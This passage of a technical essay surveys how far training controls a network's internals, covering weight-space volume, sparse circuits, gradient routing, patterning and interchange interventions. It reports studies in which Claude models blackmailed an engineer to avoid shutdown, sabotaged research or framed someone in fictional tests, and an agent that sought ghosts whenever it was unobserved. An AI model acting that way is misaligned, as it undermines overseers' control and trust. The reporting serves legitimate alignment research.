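They also suggest that networks favour functions whose outputs change only a little when the inputs change a little, whereas a scheming model would have to change its behaviour abruptly on noticing that it could escape. That seems a weak barrier, since language models routinely reverse an answer when the word "not" is added to a question.

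### Volume in weight space

A better estimate counts settings of the weights instead of functions, because a training run starts from random weights and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. The estimate for a given function is the fraction of settings that compute that function, among all those that fit the training data.

A single unit is small enough to show this exactly. Let it have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, and let its output be the sign of b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. There are 16 ways to assign an output to the four possible inputs. Draw b, w₁ and w₂ independently from the same bell curve, and the 16 tables turn out to be far from equally likely:

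| Kind of table | Number of tables | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, or depends on one input | 6 | 10.8% |
| Depends on both inputs, like AND and OR | 8 | 4.4% |
| Depends on whether the inputs match | 2 | 0% |

The simplest tables take up the most volume. For example, the unit copies x₁ whenever w₁ is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other two numbers.

If we add two training examples, with output +1 when both inputs are +1 and output −1 when both are −1, four tables fit: copy x₁, copy x₂, AND, and OR. Counting tables gives each a probability of 25%, but counting weights gives 36% to each copying rule and 14% each to AND and OR. A designer who intended "copy x₁" is therefore more likely to get the intended rule than one who intended AND, but will still often get the wrong one, because "copy x₂" fits just as well and is just as simple. So a bias towards simplicity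 makes a training recipe more likely to produce the intended solution only if that solution is simpler than its rivals.

Chris Mingard and colleagues (2021) tested whether volume predicts which functions training produces in practical networks. They trained small networks many times on the same data and recorded how often each pattern of labels on the test inputs appeared. They then estimated how often each pattern would appear among networks with random weights that fit the training data. The two probabilities correlated closely, and both favoured simple patterns with few errors. They concluded that networks generalize mainly because of how weights map to functions, and that the optimizer and its settings have smaller effects. The probabilities for random networks were too small to measure by sampling, so the estimates relied on Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks.

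Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose (2025) estimated the volume of the region around a trained network's weights in which its behaviour changes by no more than a set amount. They moved from the weights in random directions and measured how far they could go before leaving the region. In a network with a million weights, volume grows as the millionth power of distance, so a direction that extends 1% further counts about 10^4,321 times as much. A random sample will therefore almost surely miss the directions that contribute most to the volume. Scherlis and Belrose found that earlier methods gave estimates that were too low by millions of orders of magnitude. They used information from the optimizer to find longer directions, which reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

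They also compared ordinary networks with poisoned ones of the kind Goldstein's group made, and found that the regions around the badly generalizing networks were smaller. This explains the result that seemed surprising in the counting argument, since bad solutions can be everywhere near the training path and still take up very little of the space.

Volume estimates have at least two limitations. First, both papers define their regions by behaviour, so two weight settings in the same region may compute the same answers with different circuits. The estimates therefore give little direct information about internals. Second, volume does not account for the route that training takes. The essay *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* gives the example of a landscape with two equally deep craters. A long valley leads into one, and the other is alone on a plain. The craters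 look the same near the bottom, but far more starting points drain into the one with the valley.

In a network, a valley corresponds to a solution that training can build in stages, each of which lowers the loss. A solution that lowers the loss only once several parts are in place is like the isolated crater. The essay argues that such a solution is exponentially harder to reach, so training mostly finds solutions it can build in stages. The argument is informal, and its author expects researchers to replace the frame it uses. It is also in some tension with Mingard's results, where volume alone predicted most of what training found. Those results came from small networks trained on easy data, and nobody has shown the same for a large language model, whose training usually stops well before the loss reaches a minimum.

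The same essay warns against reading too much into similar scores. Suppose a model could learn 10,000 small structures and learns each with a probability of one half. Each run will learn 5,000, give or take 50, so the losses will differ by around 1%. But two runs will share only about half of the structures they learn. The almost equal losses would result from averaging, and would not show that training had found the best solution or even the same one twice.

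### Two networks that draw the same skull

Unlike these measurements, the two skull networks of Kumar and colleagues let us compare a network's internals with an intended configuration, if we treat the orderly, evolved network as the ideal.

The orderly network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small network that took the position of a pixel and returned its colour. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, and the software randomly changed the parents' weights and connections. Nobody set out to draw a skull, but left-right symmetry appeared early, between the 20th and 36th steps of the skull's ancestry, then something like a face, and then the skull.

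Kumar and colleagues converted this network to a standard layered one, gave the same architecture new random weights, and trained it by SGD to output the same picture. The two networks' outputs look identical. Since the only inputs are pixel positions, they could display each unit's activation as a picture. In the evolved network, the early layers are already symmetric, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the SGD network, 12 layers show irregular patches, and the two sides of the skull become symmetric only at the output.

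They also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some single weights opens the mouth or makes one eye wink. In the SGD network, such changes smear the picture and break its symmetry. They describe the SGD network as fractured, because it handles one regularity with several unrelated pieces, and entangled, because those pieces interfere with things they shouldn't affect. A rotation of the activations might have hidden a more orderly structure, so they also looked at the main directions of variation and moved the weights in random directions. The SGD network still looked disordered.

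Here, training on outputs clearly missed an orderly solution that the architecture could represent. It's less clear that gradient descent caused this. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced much more bloated networks than users had found. They suspect that aiming at a fixed target matters more than the choice of optimizer.

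SGD scores only a network's outputs, while breeding also indirectly tests how the network responds to changes in its weights. Users chose among altered copies of a parent, so a network was more likely to leave descendants if its altered copies still looked interesting. This favors networks whose weights control sensible features, which is the property the weight tests measure when comparing the two procedures.

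If open-ended search causes orderly networks, automating it should produce them too. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with vision-language models, which take images and text as input. One run produced a network that draws a skull, and the paper repeated the weight test on it, adding between −1 and 1 to each weight. The picture changed smoothly and mostly still resembled a skull, unlike the picture from the earlier SGD network. But the paper found no weights that cleanly opened a mouth or closed an eye.

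Earle and colleagues call this promising and name two confounds. Their network grew by evolution while the SGD network had a fixed architecture, and their skull was much cruder than the original, so it may survive weight changes more easily because it has less detail to lose. The search was also less open-ended than the human one, since the models were instructed to evolve images that resemble familiar objects. The study has only one skull and no SGD copy of it for comparison, so the result fits the idea that the search procedure matters but doesn't show which part of the procedure is responsible.

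### From one picture to large models

Kumar and colleagues treat the skull as a metaphor for a language model, with each pixel standing for one input and the whole picture for everything the model can do. They point to signs of fracture in real models. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three when given the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. A model with one procedure for adding would do equally well with either set of objects. They also cite findings that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello tracks the board with many narrow rules, and that language models do arithmetic partly by combining rough rules of thumb.

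GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with animals. It may have acquired a single procedure for addition, or it may have covered more cases with separate ones, and we can't tell which from its answers. A mistake doesn't show that a model's internals are fractured either, because the model can have one general procedure and fail to apply it for some other reason. Three trials of one question are also very weak evidence.

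We have good reason to expect large models to differ from the skull network. When a network learns to draw one picture, training hardly favors reuse, since a separate piece for each side of the skull lowers the loss just as well. A shared procedure helps much more when a model has to add thousands of kinds of object. The networks that learned modular addition found general methods, often after first memorizing their examples. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured network, and suggest training one network on two, four or eight skulls to see whether symmetry appears inside. They expect the problem to persist where data are scarce, such as at the edges of human knowledge. The skull network shows that perfect outputs can coexist with disordered internals, but no one has measured how common this is in large models.

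### When the loss prefers an approximation

For some tasks, the intended algorithm is simple enough to write down, so researchers can check whether the loss favours it. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir (2024) did this for strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. To predict where such a string ends, a network has to count the a's and then count down through the b's.

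An LSTM, a recurrent network with an internal memory, can count exactly. It needs a memory cell that goes up by 1 for every a and down by 1 for every b, and the string ends when the cell returns to zero. At each step the network multiplies the old count by a "forget gate", which has to equal 1 to preserve the count. The gate is a sigmoid function of the weights, so it approaches 1 only as the weights grow without limit, although computer arithmetic eventually rounds it to 1.

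Suppose the gate is 0.99 instead. After ten a's the count is 9.56 rather than 10, and it first drops to zero or below on the tenth b, which is correct. With 11 a's it still drops on the tenth b, one too early, and with 100 a's it drops on the 49th. If the training strings are short, this network's predictions are as good as the exact one's, and any penalty on large weights favours it.

Even without a penalty, the exact solution does not minimize the training loss. Suppose each a is followed by another with probability 0.7, and the longest training string has 20 a's. The exact network gives probability 0.3 to the b that follows the 20th a. A network that has memorized the maximum length can give that b a probability close to 1, which lowers the training loss on that prediction by about 1.2.

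Lan and colleagues built a correct LSTM by hand and found that it was not an optimum of the standard objectives, with or without the usual penalties on the weights. Stopping training early or randomly switching off units, two other common remedies, did not fix this. The correct network became an optimum only when they replaced the objective with one based on minimum description length. That objective adds the bits needed to write down the network to the bits needed to encode the data with its help, so a weight of exactly 1 adds less to the total than a weight of 0.9873. Earlier, with Michal Geyer, they had used an evolutionary search to minimize this quantity. The search found small networks for several counting tasks, some of which they proved correct for strings of any length.

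This is the strongest support for the pessimistic premise, because the intended solution is exact and other networks have a lower loss. A better optimizer would therefore move further from the intended solution. But the failure is partly a matter of degree. A network that counts correctly to ten has learned something close to counting, and more long strings in training would move the gate closer to 1. The result is less worrying for a designer who wants a good approximation than for one who needs a guarantee.

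### Orbits without Newton

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested a case in which the intended internals are a law of physics. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position, which it learned to do very accurately. Newton's law explains these orbits with a force that grows with the masses and falls with the square of the distance. The researchers asked whether the model had learned anything like this law.

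Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet and examined how it generalized. A model that already represents the force should learn to report it from a few examples and extend it correctly to other orbits. They then searched for a formula that described the transformer's predictions. The formula did not resemble Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They concluded that the model behaved as if it had learned separate shortcuts for particular tasks.

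Accurate predictions do contain the information. If a planet's positions at three equally spaced times are p₀, p₁ and p₂, its acceleration at the middle one is approximately

(p₂ − 2p₁ + p₀) / Δt²

where Δt is the time between positions, and multiplying this by the planet's mass gives the force. A model that predicts p₂ well therefore has the acceleration almost in hand. But the training loss never asks for it. One can extend an orbit by fitting an ellipse to it, as Kepler did before Newton was born, without any notion of force.

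The experiment is a good example of outputs failing to determine the internals, and of a training method that doesn't favour the solution a physicist would want. It is weaker evidence that the model contains nothing like a force, because fine-tuning shows only which quantities a model can easily reuse. A network might compute something close to the acceleration in its middle layers, but in a form that brief fine-tuning fails to connect to the new output. Distinguishing this from a network that computes no such quantity would require examining the activations.

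### Choosing the training text

In all these cases, researchers kept the training recipe mostly unchanged and studied its results. Designers can also change the recipe until it produces better results. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence of this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They work at Anthropic, whose Claude language models had sometimes taken harmful actions in fictional tests. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail him.

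The researchers concluded that earlier safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, and that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AIs. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of text and measured its average rate of misbehavior on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

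| Added training text | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar tests in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of tests, with the AI also explaining its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these explained examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The examples in the second row always showed the right action but had little effect. Adding the reasons for the action produced most of the improvement. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set with about 1/28 as much text, although they don't resemble the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The quality of that advice mattered a lot. Before the fine-tuning, Claude Sonnet 4 itself had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company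 wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

Training on documents also affects behavior. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not involve blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers.

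These results count against a strong reading of the third premise, because the designers' intention influenced the outcome through their choice of text, even in situations that the text never described. The results also show that a model can score well on a test and still behave worse than another model elsewhere. Training directly on imitations of the tests lowered the measured rate to about 1%, but that model did worse on a broader assessment than the one trained on advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such imitations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in situations unlike its training far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

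*Teaching Claude Why* suggests that the model partly internalized the constitution, because models that recalled it better also behaved better. But this comparison measures only outputs, so it doesn't show what changed inside the models. The same correlation would appear whether the models had learned to represent the reasons for the right choice and act on them, or had learned to produce such reasons as a style of answer alongside that choice.

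Kutasov and colleagues found that the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers read this as a sign that the model had not fully taken on the character. They also say they have no mechanistic explanation for several results, including why documents work better than conversations for teaching the constitution.

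## Training that acts on the internals directly

The argument that training on outputs controls a network's internals imprecisely assumes that the loss scores only the outputs. Designers can change that by building some of the internal properties they want into the training procedure. Constructing a procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance is the hardest of three abilities that Biderman and colleagues say a science of training should provide. The easiest is predicting what a run will produce, followed by redirecting a run that is going wrong. They note that most research on circuits describes what a finished network computes and doesn't address how to instil a particular mechanism.

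Methods that try to act on a network's internals directly differ in how much they specify. The loosest limits only the number of connections, and the strictest sets every weight. The more a method specifies, the more its designer has to know about the solution beforehand.

### Limiting the number of connections

In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so training can spread one concept over many units. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made this harder in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every optimizer step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

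This constrains the network's form, but training still decides which connections survive and what they compute. To examine the result, Gao and colleagues used 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string of text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

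The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

A circuit for closing nested lists is also readable, but a programmer wouldn't have written it this way. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats the average as the depth of nesting. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 that one bracket averages over 10. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would therefore misjudge long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so sparsity made the algorithm easier to see but didn't bring it closer to the intended one.

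Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of the same ability. Widening a model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both its ability and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to pretrain a special model is a downside, which his team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

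Later research supports part of the claim about interpretability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication on simple stories that found clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with size measured in units instead of connections.

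The same replication also found circuits that looked sensible but did not match what the model was doing. In one test, the goal was to find a circuit that would predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a nonsensical task. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". In another test, the search used only sentences about one man and one woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely on sentences about two people of the same gender, where the full model was right 81% of the time.

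The author attributes the problem to the search method, not to sparse training, and suspects that replacing unused units with zero instead of their average made it worse. Gao and colleagues used averages, and also showed that removing a circuit's units made the model much worse at that circuit's task. So there is good evidence that sparse networks contain small circuits capable of these tasks, but weaker evidence that the full network relies on just those circuits in the way the diagrams suggest.

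### Choosing data by its effect on the inside

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, leave the architecture and the optimizer alone and change only how much each training example counts. They start from susceptibilities, the quantities χ that earlier research used to map the attention heads of a small language model. A susceptibility estimates how much some measured property of the network would change if one example counted slightly more. With one row per property and one column per example, the estimates form a table χ, and a small reweighting dh of the examples changes the properties by

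dμ = χ dh

Interpretability research estimates χ and studies it. Patterning starts from a desired change dμ and solves for the data:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which picks the smallest reweighting that does the job. Suppose there are one property and two examples with susceptibilities of 3 and 1. To raise the property by 1, the formula adds 0.3 to the first example's weight and 0.1 to the second's, because 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.

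Wang and Murfet first applied this to induction heads. They multiplied the loss on the text fragments most closely tied to the induction circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. At 0, induction heads hardly formed. At 1, which leaves the loss unmodified, models typically had one and sometimes two. At 4, the heads formed earlier and models often had three. As a side effect, suppressing induction changed how the models' attention heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

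In their second experiment, they tried to choose which of two algorithms a network would learn. Transformers were trained to judge whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested, but the training set left out sequences like "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Only a network that checks the nesting would reject the omitted sequences, so testing on them shows which rule it learned.

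To change which solution training favours, Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. Halving the tolerance on the loss shrinks the volume of acceptable weights around the solution by a factor of 2^λ. If training chose between two solutions with equal loss as Bayesian statistics would, it would favour the one with the smaller λ by odds of about n^Δλ, where n is the number of examples and Δλ is the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are 100 to 1. The hypothesis that gradient descent behaves this way has some support but has not been proved.

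They then looked for sequences that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other, added similar ones to the training set, and trained 100 networks on each version.

| Training set | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With sequences chosen to raise λ for nesting | 0.004 |
| With sequences chosen to raise λ for counting | 0.497 |

Both rules give the same answer on every added sequence, so no single example reveals which rule the designer prefers. Even so, the first addition worked as predicted, and all 100 networks learned to count. The second moved the average in the intended direction, but it should have done so by raising λ for counting. Instead, it lowered λ for both rules, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the formula may not hold for changes this large, because it assumes infinitely small changes to the data.

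To estimate the susceptibilities in this task, Wang and Murfet needed networks that already used each rule. Patterning then made one existing outcome more common and another less common. A designer whose training runs never found the intended algorithm would have no network from which to estimate the susceptibilities. The method also takes a lot of compute, and Wang and Murfet have tested it only on small models.

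### Routing what is learned to a chosen place

Gradient routing specifies where a network learns something. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, keep the loss and the network's outputs as they are, and change only which weights a given example can update. At a chosen layer, they replace the activations h with

m⊙h + (1 − m)⊙stopgrad(h)

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and m is a mask, usually of ones and zeros, that the designer picks for each kind of example. The stopgrad function returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The two terms add up to h, so the mask has no effect on the output. But when the program works backwards to compute the gradient, the signal passes only through units whose mask is 1.

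Suppose an input x = 1 feeds two hidden units through the weights u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1, and the output adds up their activations using v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 3. The output is 5. If the correct answer is 6, the error is −1. With a mask of (1, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the weights as follows:

| Weight | Before | Ordinary gradient | Routed gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2.1 |
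| u₂ | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| v₁ | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1.2 |
| v₂ | 3 | −1 | −1 | 3.1 |

The output rises to 5.62. Ordinary training would have changed u₂ the most, but here the mask leaves it unchanged and available for examples with the opposite mask. Both outgoing weights still change because they come after the mask, so routing controls which units come to encode an example but not which later weights use those units.

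Cloud and colleagues tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and rebuilds the pictures from it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16, and added a penalty on the size of the numbers. A separate decoder that received only the last 16 numbers could rebuild 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The results hardly varied across 20 runs. Such a split doesn't happen by itself, since a code learned from only half of the digits also works well for the other half.

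In language models, the orientation of the residual stream normally depends on the seed, so its individual coordinates have no particular meaning. Cloud and colleagues gave one coordinate a chosen meaning while training a model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next token was "California", they let only the first coordinate of the middle layers receive gradient. Afterwards, that coordinate aligned most closely with "California", but also with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted the gradient for those words. They call this absorption. Their explanation is that once a feature exists in the chosen place, it also helps predict related text, which leaves less error for other units to correct.

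Absorption matters most when labels are incomplete. In one experiment, researchers routed children's stories about forests to a set of extra units and then deleted the units. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories, deleting the units removed the model's knowledge of forest stories more thoroughly than retraining from scratch without the labelled ones. But the model also got worse at other stories, and the more text they routed, the worse it got.

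A test on a model with 700 million parameters shows how imperfect the separation can be. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology terms to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. The intended difference appeared only after brief repair training and a little retraining on biology, when the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The routing had placed virology in the chosen units, but those units had evidently also become important for much else.

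### Training towards a known algorithm

A designer who can write down the intended algorithm can specify what the units compute as well as where. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training for this purpose. The designer assigns each intermediate quantity in the algorithm to a group of units, and each training step then works like this:

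- Run the network on a source input and record the activations of one group.
- Run it on a base input, but insert the recorded activations.
- Make the same swap in the algorithm, and use its answer as the correct output.
- Update the weights to bring the network's output closer to that answer.

Their smallest example is a network that has to output "true" only when both its inputs are true. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, it computes

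h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1. With two true inputs the sum is 1.05, and with one it is at most 0.55, so the network is always right. The designer, however, wants h₁ to stand for the first input and h₂ for the second. Take h₁ from the input (true, false), which gives 0.45, and h₂ from (false, true), which gives 0.5. The algorithm now has two true values and answers "true", but the network's sum is 0.95 and it outputs "false".

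The network fails six of the 32 possible swaps. One update on the swap above raises the weighted sum from 0.95 to 1.08 and lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.95. The network then passes all 32 swaps, and its answers to the four ordinary inputs stay the same. No ordinary input produces the pair (0.45, 0.5), so training on outputs alone could not have tested it.

If the loss reaches zero on every pair of inputs, the network provably responds to these swaps exactly as the algorithm does. The loss doesn't determine how a group of units encodes its quantity. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which used the method to forecast the blood sugar of people with diabetes, notes that assigning the quantities to different units can give different results. The method doesn't necessarily reduce performance. Geiger and colleagues report that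 on one vision task and two language tasks, it led to better generalization than extra labels or extra data derived from the same algorithm.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the procedure never tests the units that the designer left unassigned. In its example, a network computes 3x + 2 by adding up three nodes. Node A, the assigned one, computes 3x + 2, and the other two compute x and −x. Those two cancel out, so the network is always right and passes every swap of A. But when the input is 1, changing the x node's value to the one it has for an input of 4 changes the output from 5 to 8, so the output depends partly on nodes that the algorithm doesn't contain.

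The strict version also swaps the activations of unassigned nodes and adds a loss that penalizes any resulting change in the output. Some unassigned nodes had large effects on the output in networks trained without this loss, and adding it made these effects much smaller. The guarantee covers only inputs like those in training, and an unassigned node may still add a constant.

Gupta and colleagues used this method to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers with known circuits, so that researchers can test whether their circuit-finding tools identify the right circuit. They assigned the steps of each algorithm to randomly chosen attention heads in the matching layer, and trained the main 16 networks until they passed every swap on the validation data. This shows that training can produce a specified circuit in a specified place for small tasks. However, it required a complete description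 of the circuit, and most of the networks perform a single simple task.

### Writing the weights, and trying to recover them

Compiled networks are not trained. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates programs written in RASP, a small programming language, into the weights of a transformer. The transformer implements the program by construction, so its internals don't vary between runs and are certain to match the intended design. But someone has to write the program, and nobody knows how to write one for a task like predicting ordinary text.

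Compiled networks also differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of their capacity. A tool that works on compiled weights might therefore fail on ordinary ones, so Gupta and colleagues took 85 of their circuits from Tracr and trained new networks to implement them. The trained versions had weights distributed much more like those of ordinary networks. Very different weights can thus implement the same algorithm, depending on whether a compiler or gradient descent produced them.

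Teacher-student experiments test whether training on a network's outputs alone can recover its weights. A student network with random starting weights learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network whose weights are known. The student can recover the teacher's weights only up to symmetries, such as the order of the units. Students of the same size as their teacher often fail to do even that, because training gets stuck.

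For example, suppose a teacher computes ReLU(x) and a student with one unit computes a·ReLU(wx), where a and w start as small random numbers from the same normal distribution. If w starts negative, the unit is inactive on every positive input, so the gradient there is zero and the student never learns the function. If w starts positive but a is negative and larger in magnitude, training pushes w down to zero, where the unit gets stuck. Three-eighths of the starting points lead to the right function.

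With ten units, only one has to start well, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (5/8)^10, or about 99%. But the student fits the teacher whenever the products aw of its active units add up to 1, which can happen in infinitely many ways. A wider student is therefore much more likely to learn the teacher's function, though much less likely to have the teacher's weights. In this example, one could merge the active units after training because they all do the same thing.

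Larger networks can escape poor solutions in a related way. In work that Martinelli and colleagues review, researchers duplicated one unit of a small network stuck at a poor solution. The resulting line of equal loss usually consists of saddle points, from which moving in some direction lowers the loss, so a few extra units make training considerably easier. Escape isn't guaranteed, since some of the networks without biases that Martinelli and colleagues trained ended on such a line.

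### Meeting the measure without the arrangement

A general objection to all the methods that rely on training is that they can't act on the intended arrangement directly. Each one acts on a measurable proxy, such as the number of connections, a susceptibility or the response to a swap. A network can satisfy the proxy without having the arrangement, just as it can produce the right outputs without the right internals. For example, the network that computes 3x + 2 with two superfluous nodes responded correctly to swaps without having the intended arrangement.

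In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer trained to classify images, then fine-tuned it to restore its accuracy. A measure of how cleanly the weights divide into separate groups rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% pruning and to 1.03 at 90%. The circuits for recognizing particular classes did not shrink, although many researchers would expect such a network to make its decisions in a simpler way. The circuits took up 15.0% of the units in the original network and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the pruned ones. They contained fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

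Zhang pruned networks after training, while Gao and colleagues trained theirs under the constraint, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Zhang's result means that sparse or modular weights alone are not evidence of a simpler computation.

One response is to close each gap as it appears, as Gupta and colleagues did with their strict loss. Another researcher, commenting on the replication of the sparse circuits, proposes something similar for circuit searches. Removing all the unused units at once lets the search pick removals whose errors cancel out, so the researcher suggests removing random subsets, or subsets chosen to do the most damage. Tests like these rule out many false matches, but once a test becomes part of training, passing it is weaker evidence. The best evidence then comes from predictions that were not used in training or the search, such as the failure on long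 lists.

Cloud and colleagues take a different approach, gradient routing, which adds no internal score to the loss, so there is no such score for training to satisfy in an unintended way. They tested it on an agent that moves around a small grid and ends each episode on a diamond or a ghost. The designers want the agent to reach diamonds, but they can check where it ended in only some episodes, and its input shows which squares they can check. Ordinary training with rewards produced an agent that avoided ghosts when the check applied and went to nearby ghosts when it didn't. With routing, the checked episodes trained a separate module for each destination, and the researchers then used only the diamond module. With checks on 5% of squares, the routed agent did as well as the other methods did with six times as many.

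This removes the incentive to satisfy a proxy, but what a module contains is still uncertain. The mask determines which weights an example can change, but what those weights compute still depends on training. The agent's world had 25 squares and two destinations, so the researchers could watch what the diamond module did. They could not do that for the 80 units per layer that held the virology, and deleting those units hurt performance on ordinary text more than on biology.

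## How much behaviour varies between runs and how far it can be predicted

Most people who rely on a network test it without ever looking inside, and expect it to keep behaving as it did in the tests. Developers who retrain it with the same recipe usually expect the new network to behave the same way. If separate runs always produced the same outputs, differences in their weights and circuits would matter much less. How closely the outputs agree depends heavily on the inputs.

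### Predictions on ordinary text

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), so one can compare two runs by comparing their probabilities on the same text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s))

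Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two runs give to token s, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the runs agree exactly. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, and one run gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the other gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.19.

They compared five runs of the Pythia language models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using checkpoints from throughout training. The runs went through four phases:

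- Until about step 16, every run gives all tokens roughly the same probability, and the divergence hardly changes.
- Between steps 16 and 256, the runs quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is. They still mostly ignore the context.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they quickly grow apart as they start to use the context.
- After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do this faster. The smallest barely do it at all, and end training about as far apart as they began.

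The loss keeps falling through all four phases, so the runs move closer to the true distribution of text between steps 256 and 2,000, even though they move further from each other. This can happen if they learn the same things in a different order. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the first follows one phrase 90% of the time and another phrase 10% of the time. Initially, both runs give it a probability of 0.5 after either phrase, so they agree and each has a loss of 0.69. Then one run learns the right probability for the first phrase only, and the other for the second phrase only. Both losses fall to 0.51, but the average divergence between the runs rises from 0 to 0.44. The divergence returns to 0 once each run has learned both phrases.

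The smallest models may have learned a lot in common during training, even though their predictions are as far apart as those of untrained networks. Untrained networks agree fairly well only because they all spread their probability almost evenly.

Agreement also varies with the kind of word. Runs agreed best on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they agreed less at the end of training than at the start. An average over all tokens therefore understates how much runs differ on the words that carry most of a text's specific content.

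The slow return to agreement begins at about the time induction heads, the attention heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text, form. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilize training, but the timing alone doesn't establish this. They also caution that the learning rate changes during the early steps, which may affect the pattern.

### Benchmark scores

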